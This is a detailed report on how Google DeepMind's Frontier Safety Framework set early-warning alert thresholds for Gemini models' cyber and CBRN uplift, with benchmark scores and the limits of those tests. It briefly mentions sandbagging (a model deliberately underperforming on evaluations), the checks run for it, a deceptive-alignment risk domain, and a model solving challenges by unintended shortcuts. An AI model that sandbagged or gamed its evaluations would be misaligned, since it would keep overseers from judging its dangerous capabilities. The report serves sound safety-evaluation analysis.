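# Google's 2025 Alerts on Gemini: Early-Warning Thresholds for Cyber and CBRN Uplift

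## Google's capability levels and how an alert threshold is meant to work

Gemini is a family of large AI models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google tests the strongest of them for abilities that could help an attacker do severe harm. Its safety rules call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a "critical capability level" (CCL). An alert threshold is an internal warning level set below a CCL. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks in spring 2025. In August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a variant that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel, reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In November, Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber threshold but not the CBRN one, under definitions that Google had rewritten in September.

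| Model | Cyber Uplift Level 1 | CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Alert met; CCL not reached | Alert not met; CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert met; CCL not reached | Alert met; Google could not rule out the CCL in August 2025, and said in November that the model had not met it |
| Gemini 3 Pro (new definitions) | Alert met; CCL not reached | Alert not met; CCL not reached |

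The entries are Google's own findings. They come from two model cards (documents a developer publishes with a model), the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* and the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, and from the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, all published by Google DeepMind in 2025.

### The framework and its levels

The thresholds belong to the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind's own rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and deciding when to add safeguards. Google DeepMind lists four versions: 1.0 of 17 May 2024, 2.0 of 4 February 2025, 3.0 of 22 September 2025 and 3.1 of 17 April 2026. Version 2.0 was in force when Google tested the two Gemini 2.5 models, so their alerts should be understood as that version defines them. Version 3.0 applied to Gemini 3 Pro. Version 3.1 added another kind of level in some domains, the "tracked capability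 level", which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in a later addition to its post on version 3.0.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes a critical capability level (CCL) as a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Google says it chose the levels to be conservative, and that it is unclear how much real-world harm would result if a model reached one.

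Three of the framework's domains concern misuse: CBRN, cyber, and machine learning R&D, meaning help with speeding up AI development. A fourth, exploratory domain covers "deceptive alignment", the risk that a system purposefully undermines human control. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had a biosecurity domain instead of CBRN and named chemical, radiological and nuclear risks only as candidates for inclusion.

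In version 2.0 of the framework, a model reaches CBRN Uplift Level 1 when it could give a "low-resourced actor" significant help with dual-use scientific protocols, and that help would bring a "substantial increase" in the actor's ability to cause mass casualties. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures that have legitimate uses but could also be used for weapons. The framework does not define "low-resourced actor", but the term most naturally means a person or small group without much money, equipment or trained staff. That reading fits Google's remark that such actors are unlikely to pose much of a threat of stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

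A model reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 when it can "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and so bring "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more", meaning at least a factor of ten. If an operation used to cost $2 million in salaries, tools and time (an invented figure), a model at this level would reduce that to $200,000 or less. Google's examples of high impact include stealing or deleting sensitive data at an organization with strong security, and causing large-scale, predictable effects on critical national infrastructure. The level concerns attackers who are already "fairly well-resourced", whereas the corresponding level in version 1.0 concerned a model that could enable an amateur to carry out a sophisticated and severe attack.

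Version 2.0 has a second cyber level, Cyber Autonomy Level 1, for models that drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organizations, for instance by automating the attacks. The 2025 cyber alert did not concern this level.

"Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using the model, so each definition needs a starting point for the comparison. This is a world without generative AI for CBRN, and the AI technology and tools of 2024 for cyber. Time that an attacker could already save with a 2024 chatbot therefore does not count, which makes the cyber level harder to reach than if the tenfold gain were measured against unaided work. Such comparisons are common among AI developers. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a survey from an industry body, safety frameworks are especially valuable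 where a model adds risk beyond what similarly effective existing tools pose.

Neither definition specifies a test score. Google measures hacking ability largely by counting how many practice challenges a model solves, while the CCL is defined in terms of attackers' budgets, so someone has to interpret the results. In the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind says that cybersecurity experts review them and decide whether the model has reached the level. In the CBRN domain, experts also grade written answers. Google has not published the number of solved challenges, or the grade, that triggers either alert.

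### The safety buffer

If a company tests its models at intervals and checks only for the CCL itself, a model could pass that level between tests and go into use before anyone knew. Google therefore runs what it calls early-warning evaluations and compares the results with an alert threshold that it sets, in the words of Google DeepMind's 2.5 Pro card, "significantly below the actual CCLs". The distance between the alert threshold and the CCL is the safety buffer.

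The buffer supports an inference about future models. If the newest model stays below the alert threshold, Google says "we can assume" that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. A month later, Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini 2.5* made the softer claim that such models are "unlikely" to reach it. The softer wording is more defensible because an inference about future models can fail, though Google attaches no probability to it.

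Google gives the rule in words only, but it comes to a simple inequality. Put the CCL and the alert on the same test scale and call them C and A. Let g be the fastest gain per month that Google expects, and T the number of months between tests. A model that narrowly misses the alert scores just under A. By the next round, its successors can have climbed by at most g × T. They stay below the CCL only if A + g × T is no greater than C, which gives:

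A ≤ C − g × T

The alert has to sit at least g × T below the CCL.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a test runs from 0 to 100, the CCL corresponds to 80, the fastest expected gain is 5 points a month, and Google tests every 4 months. The buffer must then be at least 20 points, so the alert can be no higher than 60. With the alert set at 60, a model that scores 58 doesn't trigger it, because even at the fastest expected rate its successors would reach only 78 before the next round of tests. A model that scores 63 does trigger it, because although it is 17 points below the CCL, a successor could reach 83 within four months. Google would then need to test again within 3.4 months to stay ahead of the CCL, which is why more frequent testing is a natural first response to an alert.

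If progress speeds up to 8 points a month, the old arrangement no longer works, and Google must either lower the alert threshold to 48 or test every two and a half months. In Version 2.0, Google DeepMind says it may run the tests more often or adjust the alert threshold if the pace of progress makes the buffer inadequate.

This reasoning requires a limit on how fast capabilities can improve. Google calls this premise the approximate continuity assumption, and Shah and colleagues (2025) defend it most fully in section 3.5 of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They assume that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with three inputs (computation, research effort and data), without large jumps relative to those inputs. They explicitly do not assume the same about calendar time, because AI systems may come to do much of the research on AI. The inputs would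 then grow faster, and a month would bring more progress than it used to. The g in the inequality is therefore steady only if the inputs grow steadily.

The first version of the framework took account of this by measuring the buffer in inputs. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time "effective compute" grew sixfold, and also for every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's main training run. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, the amount of data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. A sixfold increase corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Google planned to use early-warning tests that it felt confident a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the CCL. Tests on this schedule become more frequent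 when development speeds up. To use two invented growth rates, a sixfold increase would take a little over nine months if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and a little over six months if it grew thirtyfold.

When it announced version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) said it would run the tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a CCL. A critical commentary, *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that the sixfold and three-month intervals were an aim, not a commitment. Version 2.0 dropped the figures and says Google intends to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", as well as any model that could show an exceptional increase in capabilities over earlier ones. The "next regular testing interval" on which the 2.5 Pro card relies therefore has no published length. Google also hasn't published the alert threshold, the expected rate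 of progress or the score that would correspond to the CCL, so outsiders cannot check whether its numbers satisfy the inequality.

### Two ways the buffer can fail

An alert threshold fails most obviously when a new model improves on the last one by more than the buffer. In the invented example, if a model scores 58 and its successor scores 25 points higher, the successor reaches 83, which is past the CCL, without any earlier alert.

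Shah and colleagues collect evidence that such sudden jumps in capability are rare. Progress on broad collections of tests has been fairly predictable. Owen (2024), whom they cite, could forecast overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted the average score on 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model they were predicting. Progress on single tasks is less predictable, but most reported sudden gains are within 50 points, and Shah and colleagues found only a few cases of a model going from chance level to above 90 percent. Their two examples are GPT-3 on a set of math word problems and GPT-4 on a task its designers chose because it was hard for language models. Both gains came with about ten times as much training compute or more.

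This is decent evidence for smooth progress in general ability, but weaker support for an alert on one particular ability such as hacking. An error of 20 points would use up the entire buffer in the example above, and a jump of 40 points on a single kind of task would not be unusual given the record that Shah and colleagues describe. They accept this, and say that less predictable progress requires wider margins. They argue that sudden gains are tolerable as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. A model that suddenly excels at one skill will probably still lack others that a real attack needs.

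The bottleneck argument is stronger than it may look for Cyber Uplift Level 1, because the level is defined by the *overall* cost of an attack. If a model made one stage free, the total cost would fall tenfold only if that stage had accounted for at least 90 percent of it, so a large improvement in one skill would seldom be enough. But a new generation of models tends to improve on many skills at once, and the bottleneck argument does not apply to that case.

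The other failure is a test that misses part of what the model can do. What a model achieves on a hacking exercise depends on the instructions it gets, on the number of attempts, and on its "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep track of a plan. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's full ability elicitation. If their elicitation falls short by e points, the model is really e points closer to the CCL than its score suggests, and the inequality has to make room for that:

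A ≤ C − g × T − e

With e at 10 in the invented example, the highest safe alert drops from 60 to 50.

In a footnote in the 2.5 Pro card, Google DeepMind notes that the performance of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, on the hacking challenges had risen significantly since the first published results. It thinks the likely reasons are better post-training (the training that comes after the main run) and better scaffolding. Better post-training improves the model itself, while the gain from scaffolding is ability that the earlier test had not brought out.

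Shah and colleagues raise the same problem as a caveat to their own evidence. Many academic studies of sudden gains vary only the size of the model and keep the scaffolding fixed, so they may understate how much ability can change when both vary. Shah and colleagues worry most that somebody outside the company could find a better technique that works through ordinary access to a model already on the market. Users would then suddenly have capabilities that no safety test had covered, and tests run only when a new model appears would miss them.

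Version 2.0 addresses part of this. Google DeepMind says it tries to give the models it tests suitable scaffolding and other aids, so that it evaluates the systems people are likely to build with them. It also lists elicitation as an area for future work.

A test can also miss an ability simply by not covering it. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, Google's older hacking challenges were of little use for assessing Cyber Uplift Level 1, because a model that did badly on them could still speed up human attackers at stages of an attack that the challenges left out. Google DeepMind added a broader set of about 50 challenges partly for this reason.

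### The rule in use on Gemini 2.5

The 2.5 Pro model card shows Google applying the rule twice, first from one generation to the next. Google DeepMind writes that its tests on Gemini 2.0 made it confident that the 2.5 generation would probably stay below the CCLs. It then tested the March 2025 version of 2.5 Pro and found that it had crossed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1 without reaching the CCL. If Google is right about the CCL, the buffer worked as intended, because the models went from below the alert threshold to somewhere between it and the CCL in one generation, and Google was alerted before they went further.

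The second use came in May, when Google released an updated version with noticeably better coding scores. Google did not test the new version for CBRN, machine learning R&D or deceptive alignment. The March version had stayed below those alert thresholds, and under the rule that was enough to call its successor unlikely to reach the CCLs. The March version had already crossed the cyber threshold, however, so Google repeated some of the cyber tests. The card has results for the May version on the new set of challenges but none on the older hacking suite. The new version did about as well as the old one, and Google concluded that it too was below the CCL.

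All this follows the rule. It also means that most of the assurance for the May version was inferred from an earlier model and depended on alert thresholds that nobody outside Google can inspect.

In the June technical report, Google DeepMind instead says it ran its full suite of evaluations because 2.5 Pro had improved markedly on 2.0 Pro across the board. The two accounts are compatible, since version 2.0 of the framework asks for tests after an exceptional improvement as well as at regular intervals. They still offer different kinds of reassurance, because tests on Gemini 2.0 can justify a guess about Gemini 2.5, but only tests on Gemini 2.5 can confirm it.

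Deep Think tested the rule harder. In the same June report, Google said that, for every CCL except the cyber one, models it developed before the next regular round were unlikely to reach the level. On 1 August it released Deep Think, from the same 2.5 family, and could not rule out that this model had reached the CBRN level. Google DeepMind had run full evaluations on Deep Think under the provision for exceptional improvements, citing "exceptional differences" from the 2.5 Pro models it had tested before. In November it reported that further analysis confirmed that Deep Think had not met the CBRN level as version 2.0 defined it, so on Google's account the June forecast held. Still, the family had been comfortably under the alert, and Google could not initially tell whether Deep Think was above or below the CCL. Had Google relied on its regular schedule alone, it might have learned this only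 after release.

### What an alert commits Google to

Under Version 2.0, once a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind will assess how close the model is to the CCL and analyze the risk, bringing in internal and external experts "as needed". It uses this analysis to draw up and apply a response plan. A corporate body, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council, reviews and approves the plan.

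The framework leaves the contents of the plan almost entirely open. If the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may consist of further tests. If existing safeguards look insufficient, it "may involve" halting release or further development until better ones are ready. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google chose more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. Version 1.0 sounded firmer. If a model crossed the threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind "would put on hold" its release or development, or else take additional measures, such as more precise tests. The second option made that commitment loose too, although version 1.0 listed a pause first.

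The heavier requirements begin at the CCL. Before the general release of a model that has reached one, Google has to prepare a safety case, a written argument with evidence that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level, and a corporate body has to find it adequate. General release means public release for production use without significant restrictions, so a restricted trial could fall outside the requirement. The recommended protection against theft of the model's weights also applies at the CCL, and for both Uplift Level 1 CCLs it is roughly the second level on a security scale from RAND, an American research organization. Google "aims" to inform government authorities only when a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

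An alert alone triggers none of these. Google can release a model that has crossed an alert threshold without making a safety case or telling any government. Version 2.0 also sets no deadline for the response plan and does not require Google to publish it. The judgment that a model is over the alert threshold but under the CCL therefore matters a great deal, and Google made that judgment about cyber for all three models in the table.

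Even the firmer provisions are voluntary. Google DeepMind calls the framework exploratory, reserves the right to change it, and says its adherence may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules.

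## The cyber alert: tests and results from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro

Google judged the cyber abilities of all three models mainly by capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model uses a command line to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden text, the "flag". Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't. Google has used the format as an early-warning test since the first Gemini generation. According to the technical report on those models, *Gemini* (2023), the best of them solved some entry-level challenges, but all struggled with tasks that required longer exploration and planning.

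By spring 2025 Google had two suites of challenges. The older one is relevant only to whether a model could carry out an attack by itself. The newer one, the key skills benchmark, is Google's main evidence on whether a model could help a human attacker.

### The older suite

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the older suite in 2024. Its 76 easy challenges come from a public collection called InterCode-CTF and are at the level of a college student. Google wrote the 13 medium challenges, which are at graduate level. The 13 hard ones come from Hack the Box, a training platform for hackers, and Google rates them at the level of an experienced professional.

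| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 75/76 | 10/13 | 1/13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June report | 74/76 | 11/13 | 1/13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 73/76 | 13/13 | 3/13 |

Poor results on this suite can rule out Cyber Autonomy Level 1, the level for cheap or fully automated attacks, but not Cyber Uplift Level 1. The suite had also stopped distinguishing between Google's models. In the June technical report, Google DeepMind said that the easy and medium parts had become too easy and the hard part was still too difficult, so all three gave little signal. It had retired the suite by November.

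Earlier results on the easy part of the tests are a reason to be careful about low scores. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), a thesis on hacking by AI systems, summarizes Google's early cyber results as a finding of minimal risk. Phuong and colleagues had reported 29 percent success on InterCode-CTF. Later that year, *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reported 95 percent with straightforward prompting and a simple agent, and concluded that earlier studies had not brought out the models' full ability. Part of the gap may come from differences in the models tested.

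### From the cost of an attack to a set of challenges

The key skills benchmark is based on the time, money and skill that attacks require. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that the main cyber danger of advanced AI is that it can drastically reduce what attackers need for previously demanding stages of an attack. For example, experts can take months to find a previously unknown software flaw. If a model does part of that work, attackers who lacked the time, money or skill may now be able to find such flaws.

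Rodriguez and his co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, put together a "basket" of typical attacks, modelled on the basket of goods used to measure inflation. They drew on records of real breaches and on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. The basket holds seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service. For each kind, they looked for the bottlenecks, meaning the stages that cost attackers most, and picked tests of the skills needed there. The last step was to combine the results into a "cost differential score", an estimate of how much a model changes the cost of attacks.

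To check the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google what it would take to repeat thirteen major attacks from 2010 onward, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, SolarWinds and the Equifax breach. Each expert assessed two attacks, estimating how many working days and how much in direct expenses a Google security expert of median skill would need for each stage without AI tools. The team converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost.

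| Stage of the attack | Average share of cost | Average cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 19.2% | $44,800 | 7 |
| Weaponization (building the malicious tool) | 35.9% | $206,700 | 9 |
| Delivery (getting it to the target) | 8.3% | $15,800 | 4 |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to gain access) | 9.8% | $19,300 | 4 |
| Installation (securing a lasting foothold) | 3.2% | $8,300 | 2 |
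| Command and control (steering the compromised machines) | 6.4% | $17,300 | 3 |
| Actions on objectives (theft, sabotage, encryption) | 17.6% | $525,000 | 5 |

Taken at face value, these shares imply that a model would have to reduce costs at most stages of an attack to reach the tenfold saving in version 2.0 of the framework. If a model made weaponization free, the attack would still cost almost two thirds of what it did before. With reconnaissance free as well, about 45 percent of the cost would remain, a saving of a little more than twofold. Even starting with the most expensive stages, a model would have to make five of the seven free to cut the total tenfold. Cutting the cost of every stage to a tenth would also be enough.

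This is only a rough guide, because the shares are averages over very different attacks and the underlying estimates are uncertain. Excluding SolarWinds alone lowers the average cost of the last stage from $525,000 to $16,500. For six of the thirteen attacks, only one expert made an estimate, and a second commented on it. The experts' baseline was also an attacker with no AI, whereas the CCL in force for the 2.5 models counted only savings beyond what the AI tools of 2024 already offered.

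For the tests themselves, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 challenges from the library of Pattern Labs, an outside company. The challenges had never been public, so the models were unlikely to have met the solutions in training. Some ask the model to find and exploit a flaw on one machine. Others ask it to work without setting off detection software, or to move through a simulated network toward a broader goal. Google's later documents sort the skills into four areas:

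- reconnaissance, which includes research on the target
- tool development, meaning writing software for an attack
- tool usage, meaning routine work with ordinary and specialist tools
- operational security, meaning staying hidden during and after an operation

Two of the 50 challenges are trivial tasks that check whether a model can follow instructions. Google sometimes gives the total as 48, probably because it leaves these two out. The rest are 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard challenges. An easy challenge involves a common vulnerability in a new setting, and a medium one takes several steps. A hard one requires combining several insights and doing some non-trivial programming, and is difficult even for experienced practitioners.

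The paper reports results for one model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved both trivial tasks, 4 easy challenges, 4 medium ones and 1 hard one. Its success rate was 40 percent in operational security and 30 percent in malware development, but only 11 percent in reconnaissance and 6 percent in exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made simple syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies, or got stuck trying small variations of an approach that had failed. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that models like this one mainly add speed and scale to what attackers can already do.

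The paper also lists measures that would bear directly on cost, such as how long the model takes compared with a human, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat a task against many targets, but the published results are about solve rates. The paper includes a heat map of potential savings, but neither it nor Google's later model cards give a formula for converting solved challenges into dollars.

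### The scores and how far they can be compared

The first row below comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, and the others come from Google's own documents on each model.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Attempts per challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4/8 | 4/28 | 1/12 | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 6/8 | 11/28 | 4/12 | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May version | 5/8 | 13/28 | 4/12 | Not stated |
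| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June report | 7/8 | 14/28 | 6/12 | 30–50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 6/8 | 17/28 | 4/12 | 50 on hard, 32–46 on the rest |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 11/12 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, new end-to-end set | – | – | 0/13 | Not stated |

Deep Think scored lower on the hard challenges than the June version of 2.5 Pro, but the tests had changed in between. According to the Deep Think card, Google DeepMind had revised a few of the challenges to make them more realistic. This made them harder and lowered older models' scores, and Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro on the revised set. The scores of 4 in March and 4 in August are therefore not comparable. Google also tested a preliminary version of Deep Think, whose thinking prompt differed slightly from that of the released version, though it doesn't believe this affected its assessment.

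Google puts the most emphasis on a comparison in the Gemini 3 Pro report, which says the number of hard challenges solved nearly doubled, from 6 for the 2.5 models to 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 6 in June, before the revision, and the report doesn't specify which version of the challenges the 6 refers to. Google may well have run 2.5 Pro again, since an appendix gives it 100 attempts per challenge, compared with 30 to 50 in the June report and 50 in the Deep Think card.

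According to the same appendix, Gemini 3 Pro also had three tools that no earlier model received: a Python tool in Windows environments, a tool for reading long files in Linux environments, and web search in all environments. Its step limits were also higher than the 40 steps per attempt that earlier models had. Google acknowledges that these changes prevent a strict comparison, and explains that it cares more about measuring the newest model accurately than about keeping the historical record consistent.

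That is the right priority for a safety test, because any real attacker has a search engine. But it means nobody outside Google can tell how much of the rise from 6 to 11 came from the model and how much from the tools. Running 2.5 Pro with the new tools would have helped separate the two, but Google reported no such run.

In two of the 11 solutions, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut that the challenge's designers had not intended. Google DeepMind says its experts read the transcripts, decided that the model could probably have solved both challenges in the intended way, and counted them as a precaution. Without them, the score is 9 of 12, still well above any earlier figure.

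### Solved at least once

Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt finds the flag. Suppose a model has probability p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With N attempts, the chance that the challenge counts as solved is

1 − (1 − p)^N

The next table shows this for a model that succeeds 2 percent of the time, and how many of twelve challenges it would solve on average if all were equally hard for it.

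| Attempts (N) | Chance that the challenge counts as solved | Expected score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 50 | 64% | 7.6 |
| 75 | 78% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 87% | 10.4 |

A model could go from 2 solved challenges to 10 without getting any better at hacking, just because the testers let it try more often. Google gave the Gemini 2.0 models 10 to 30 attempts and gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 100, so some of the apparent progress between those two generations may come from the extra attempts. For example, a model that solves one of twelve equally hard challenges with 10 attempts at each would be expected to solve about four with 50.

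The jump to Gemini 3 Pro is harder to explain this way. Google DeepMind lists "increased attempt budgets" among the newer model's advantages, but its own figures give Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts, compared with 100 for 2.5 Pro and 200 for the smaller 2.5 Flash. If the older generation's score of 6 out of 12 comes from the run with 100 attempts, the newer model did much better with fewer attempts.

Google uses more attempts because they give a better signal on difficult tasks where success is rare. That fits the purpose of an alert. With only 10 attempts, a test would miss a model that succeeds 2 percent of the time in more than four out of five cases, while an attacker with a large computing budget would keep trying.

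How well the rule fits depends largely on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone writing an exploit can test it on a private copy of the target's software as often as they like without anyone noticing the failures. Inside a company's network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm or lead the defenders to close the gap. The rule therefore seems about right for tool development and too generous for operational security. Weaponization was the most common bottleneck in the survey, so the work an attacker can safely repeat also accounts for much of the expense of attacks.

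The difference becomes very large when an attack has several steps. Suppose there are five, each with a 2 percent chance of success. An attacker who can check each step and repeat it until it works needs about 250 attempts on average, which a machine could manage. If the first failure ends the attack, the chance of completing all five steps is about 3 in a billion. The count of solved challenges is the same in both cases.

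Other developers use similar rules with different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes making 16 attempts per challenge and calculating pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. OpenAI compares this score with its own risk thresholds. A model that succeeds on 2 percent of attempts would have a 22 percent chance of solving a challenge by that measure, against 87 percent with Google's 100 attempts. This makes scores from different companies hard to compare. Publishing the success rate per attempt would solve most of the problem, but Google's key skills results for these three models are counts of solved challenges.

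### From the scores to "alert met, CCL not reached"

The March version of 2.5 Pro solved 21 of the 48 challenges, including 4 hard ones, and crossed the alert threshold. If the threshold is a score on this benchmark, it was no higher than that result and presumably higher than the Gemini 2.0 models' scores. Outsiders can't narrow the range much further.

Google's cybersecurity experts decide whether a model has reached the CCL. According to the Deep Think card, they look at records of individual attempts as well as the totals. They also have the cost model. For each historical attack, one or two experts estimated what every stage cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google DeepMind says it used this work to interpret the test results, but its documents don't give the resulting cost reduction for Gemini 3 Pro or the 2.5 models.

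Google argued that the two 2.5 models had not reached the CCL because they failed at least half of the hard challenges, which it regarded as the most like real attacks. In the May card, Google DeepMind wrote that 2.5 Pro struggled with "most" of these challenges. In June, after the score had risen to 6 of 12, it changed "most" to "many". In both documents, it warned that a revision within the next few months might reach the CCL. Google's reading of the results was reasonable at the time, although a model that does half of an experienced professional's exercises could already save that professional a fair amount of work.

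Google could no longer make that argument after Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all the challenges that Google had called representative of real-world attacks. Google had expected its challenges to become inadequate and had worked with the same outside company on 13 harder ones. Each simulates a complete attack, in which the model might have to scout the target, exploit a flaw, map the network behind it and then exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, and Google DeepMind took these preliminary results as confirmation that the model was still below the CCL.

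Gemini 3 Pro's score of 0 out of 13 is good evidence that it could not carry out such attacks by itself, at least with the tools and attempts that Google gave it. The score is much weaker evidence about uplift because, as Google had said in criticizing its own older suite, a model that can't finish an attack alone can still speed up a human who can. A skilled attacker might leave three of four stages to the model and do the fourth themselves. Google also didn't report how far the model got. It would score zero whether it usually failed at the last stage, where it could save an attacker a lot of work, or at the first, where it could save only a little.

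The survey suggests that a tenfold saving requires help with nearly every expensive stage of an attack. A model that never completes a whole attack probably leaves its user to do some of that work and notice where the model went wrong, so Google's verdict is plausible under the tenfold standard. By November, however, Google had replaced that standard with one based on expected harm, and the published test results don't show how a score of 0 of 13 relates to expected harm.

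A zero can also come from a broken test or from a model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google DeepMind says it checked samples of transcripts for bugs such as tool errors. It ran automated checks for sandbagging in all domains and found none. The additional manual inspection it describes covered machine learning R&D and misalignment, not cyber.

Even without such problems, capture-the-flag results are an uncertain guide to the cost of real attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this, pointing to artificial constraints and simplified scenarios, such as a single target in place of a large company's network. These simplifications can make a model look more dangerous than it is, since anyone attempting a challenge can assume that a solution exists. The tests can also understate the danger because none of the four skill areas covers social engineering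 (tricking people into giving access), although phishing is one of the seven attack types in the basket. A solved challenge also counts the same whether the model saved its user ten minutes or ten days.

Fixed sets of challenges also quickly become too easy. The best score on the hard challenges rose from 4 to 11 out of 12 between the March 2025 version of 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in November. In a survey of live competitions, *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) found that the problems the best agents still struggled to solve by mid-2026 included novel mathematical cryptography and race conditions, flaws that depend on the exact timing of events. It also cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of cyber task a leading model can reliably complete doubles every few months. Google's safety buffer therefore depends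 on having a harder set ready before a model solves the current one. Google had one in November 2025, but with only preliminary results.

### What outside testers found

Google also paid outside groups to test 2.5 Pro. They had access to the May version for several weeks but did not test the final one. They chose their own methods and could turn the model's safety filters down or off. According to Google DeepMind's June report, the cyber testers built virtual company networks with realistic flaws and simulated users, and sometimes added noisy data or active defenses. They covered social engineering and attack planning, which goes beyond the four skill areas of Google's benchmark, and examined both whether the model could speed up repetitive work and whether it gave attackers new abilities. They concluded that 2.5 Pro was capable at cybersecurity tasks and a marked improvement on Gemini 1.5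 Pro.

Google DeepMind had only interim results for Deep Think when it released the model. These results indicated cyber abilities similar to those of earlier models, and the company planned to continue testing.

The testers of Gemini 3 Pro used a similar earlier version and focused on tasks that matter in real operations. They found the model was faster than humans at some of these tasks, such as well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). It did better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Google DeepMind considered these findings consistent with its own results.

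Like Google's own tests, the outside tests found that the models were capable but still had difficulty with the hardest work. They add little evidence on whether a model had reached the CCL, because Google summarizes the findings in a few sentences, without scores or the cyber testers' names, and its own experts judged what the findings meant for the CCL. The most relevant finding is the comparison with human speed, since an attacker's time is a large part of the cost that the benchmark is meant to measure, but Google doesn't say how much faster the model was.

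## The CBRN alert: how Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was assessed

No safe equivalent of a hacking challenge exists for CBRN weapons, so Google relies on indirect evidence. It tests what a model knows, has experts grade the model's written answers, and asks experts how much an attacker would gain from using it.

### The baseline: Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the June 2025 technical report, Google DeepMind judged that 2.5 Pro had reached neither CBRN Uplift Level 1 nor the alert threshold below it. But the model gave accurate and detailed technical answers that could lower barriers at several stages of some "harm journeys", Google's term for the steps that lead to an attack. It was slightly more useful than a web search because it brought together scattered procedures and filled in missing parts.

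Google placed the model below the CCL because it did not "consistently or completely" help a user through the key bottleneck stages (steps that are both very complex and crucial to success). Google added that anyone who asked the right questions could already get many of the same ideas from Gemini 2.0. This is a weak argument about the CCL, because the CCL's baseline is a world without generative AI, so help that an older Gemini model could also give still counts in full. The argument is more relevant to how much extra risk Google created by releasing 2.5 Pro.

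Two outside groups reached similar conclusions. For chemistry and biology, a team with expertise in those fields and others, such as logistics, played attackers with an assigned mission. They got as much useful information from the model as they could and used it to build a plan within limits on time and resources. Graders assessed whether the plan was scientifically and logistically feasible. The model was often accurate about experiments and problem solving, but the steps it gave were too broad to enable an attacker.

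The other group covered radiological and nuclear risks. It first asked single questions about every stage of an attack, then held longer conversations on the most dangerous topics. It found the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. The group did not try to measure uplift, so its result doesn't show how much the answers would add to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

### What Deep Think added

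Deep Think explores several hypotheses in parallel. Google also trained it with new reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for good results, on material that included multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It scored 34.8 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, compared with 21.6 percent for 2.5 Pro. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 60.7 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for 2.5 Pro.

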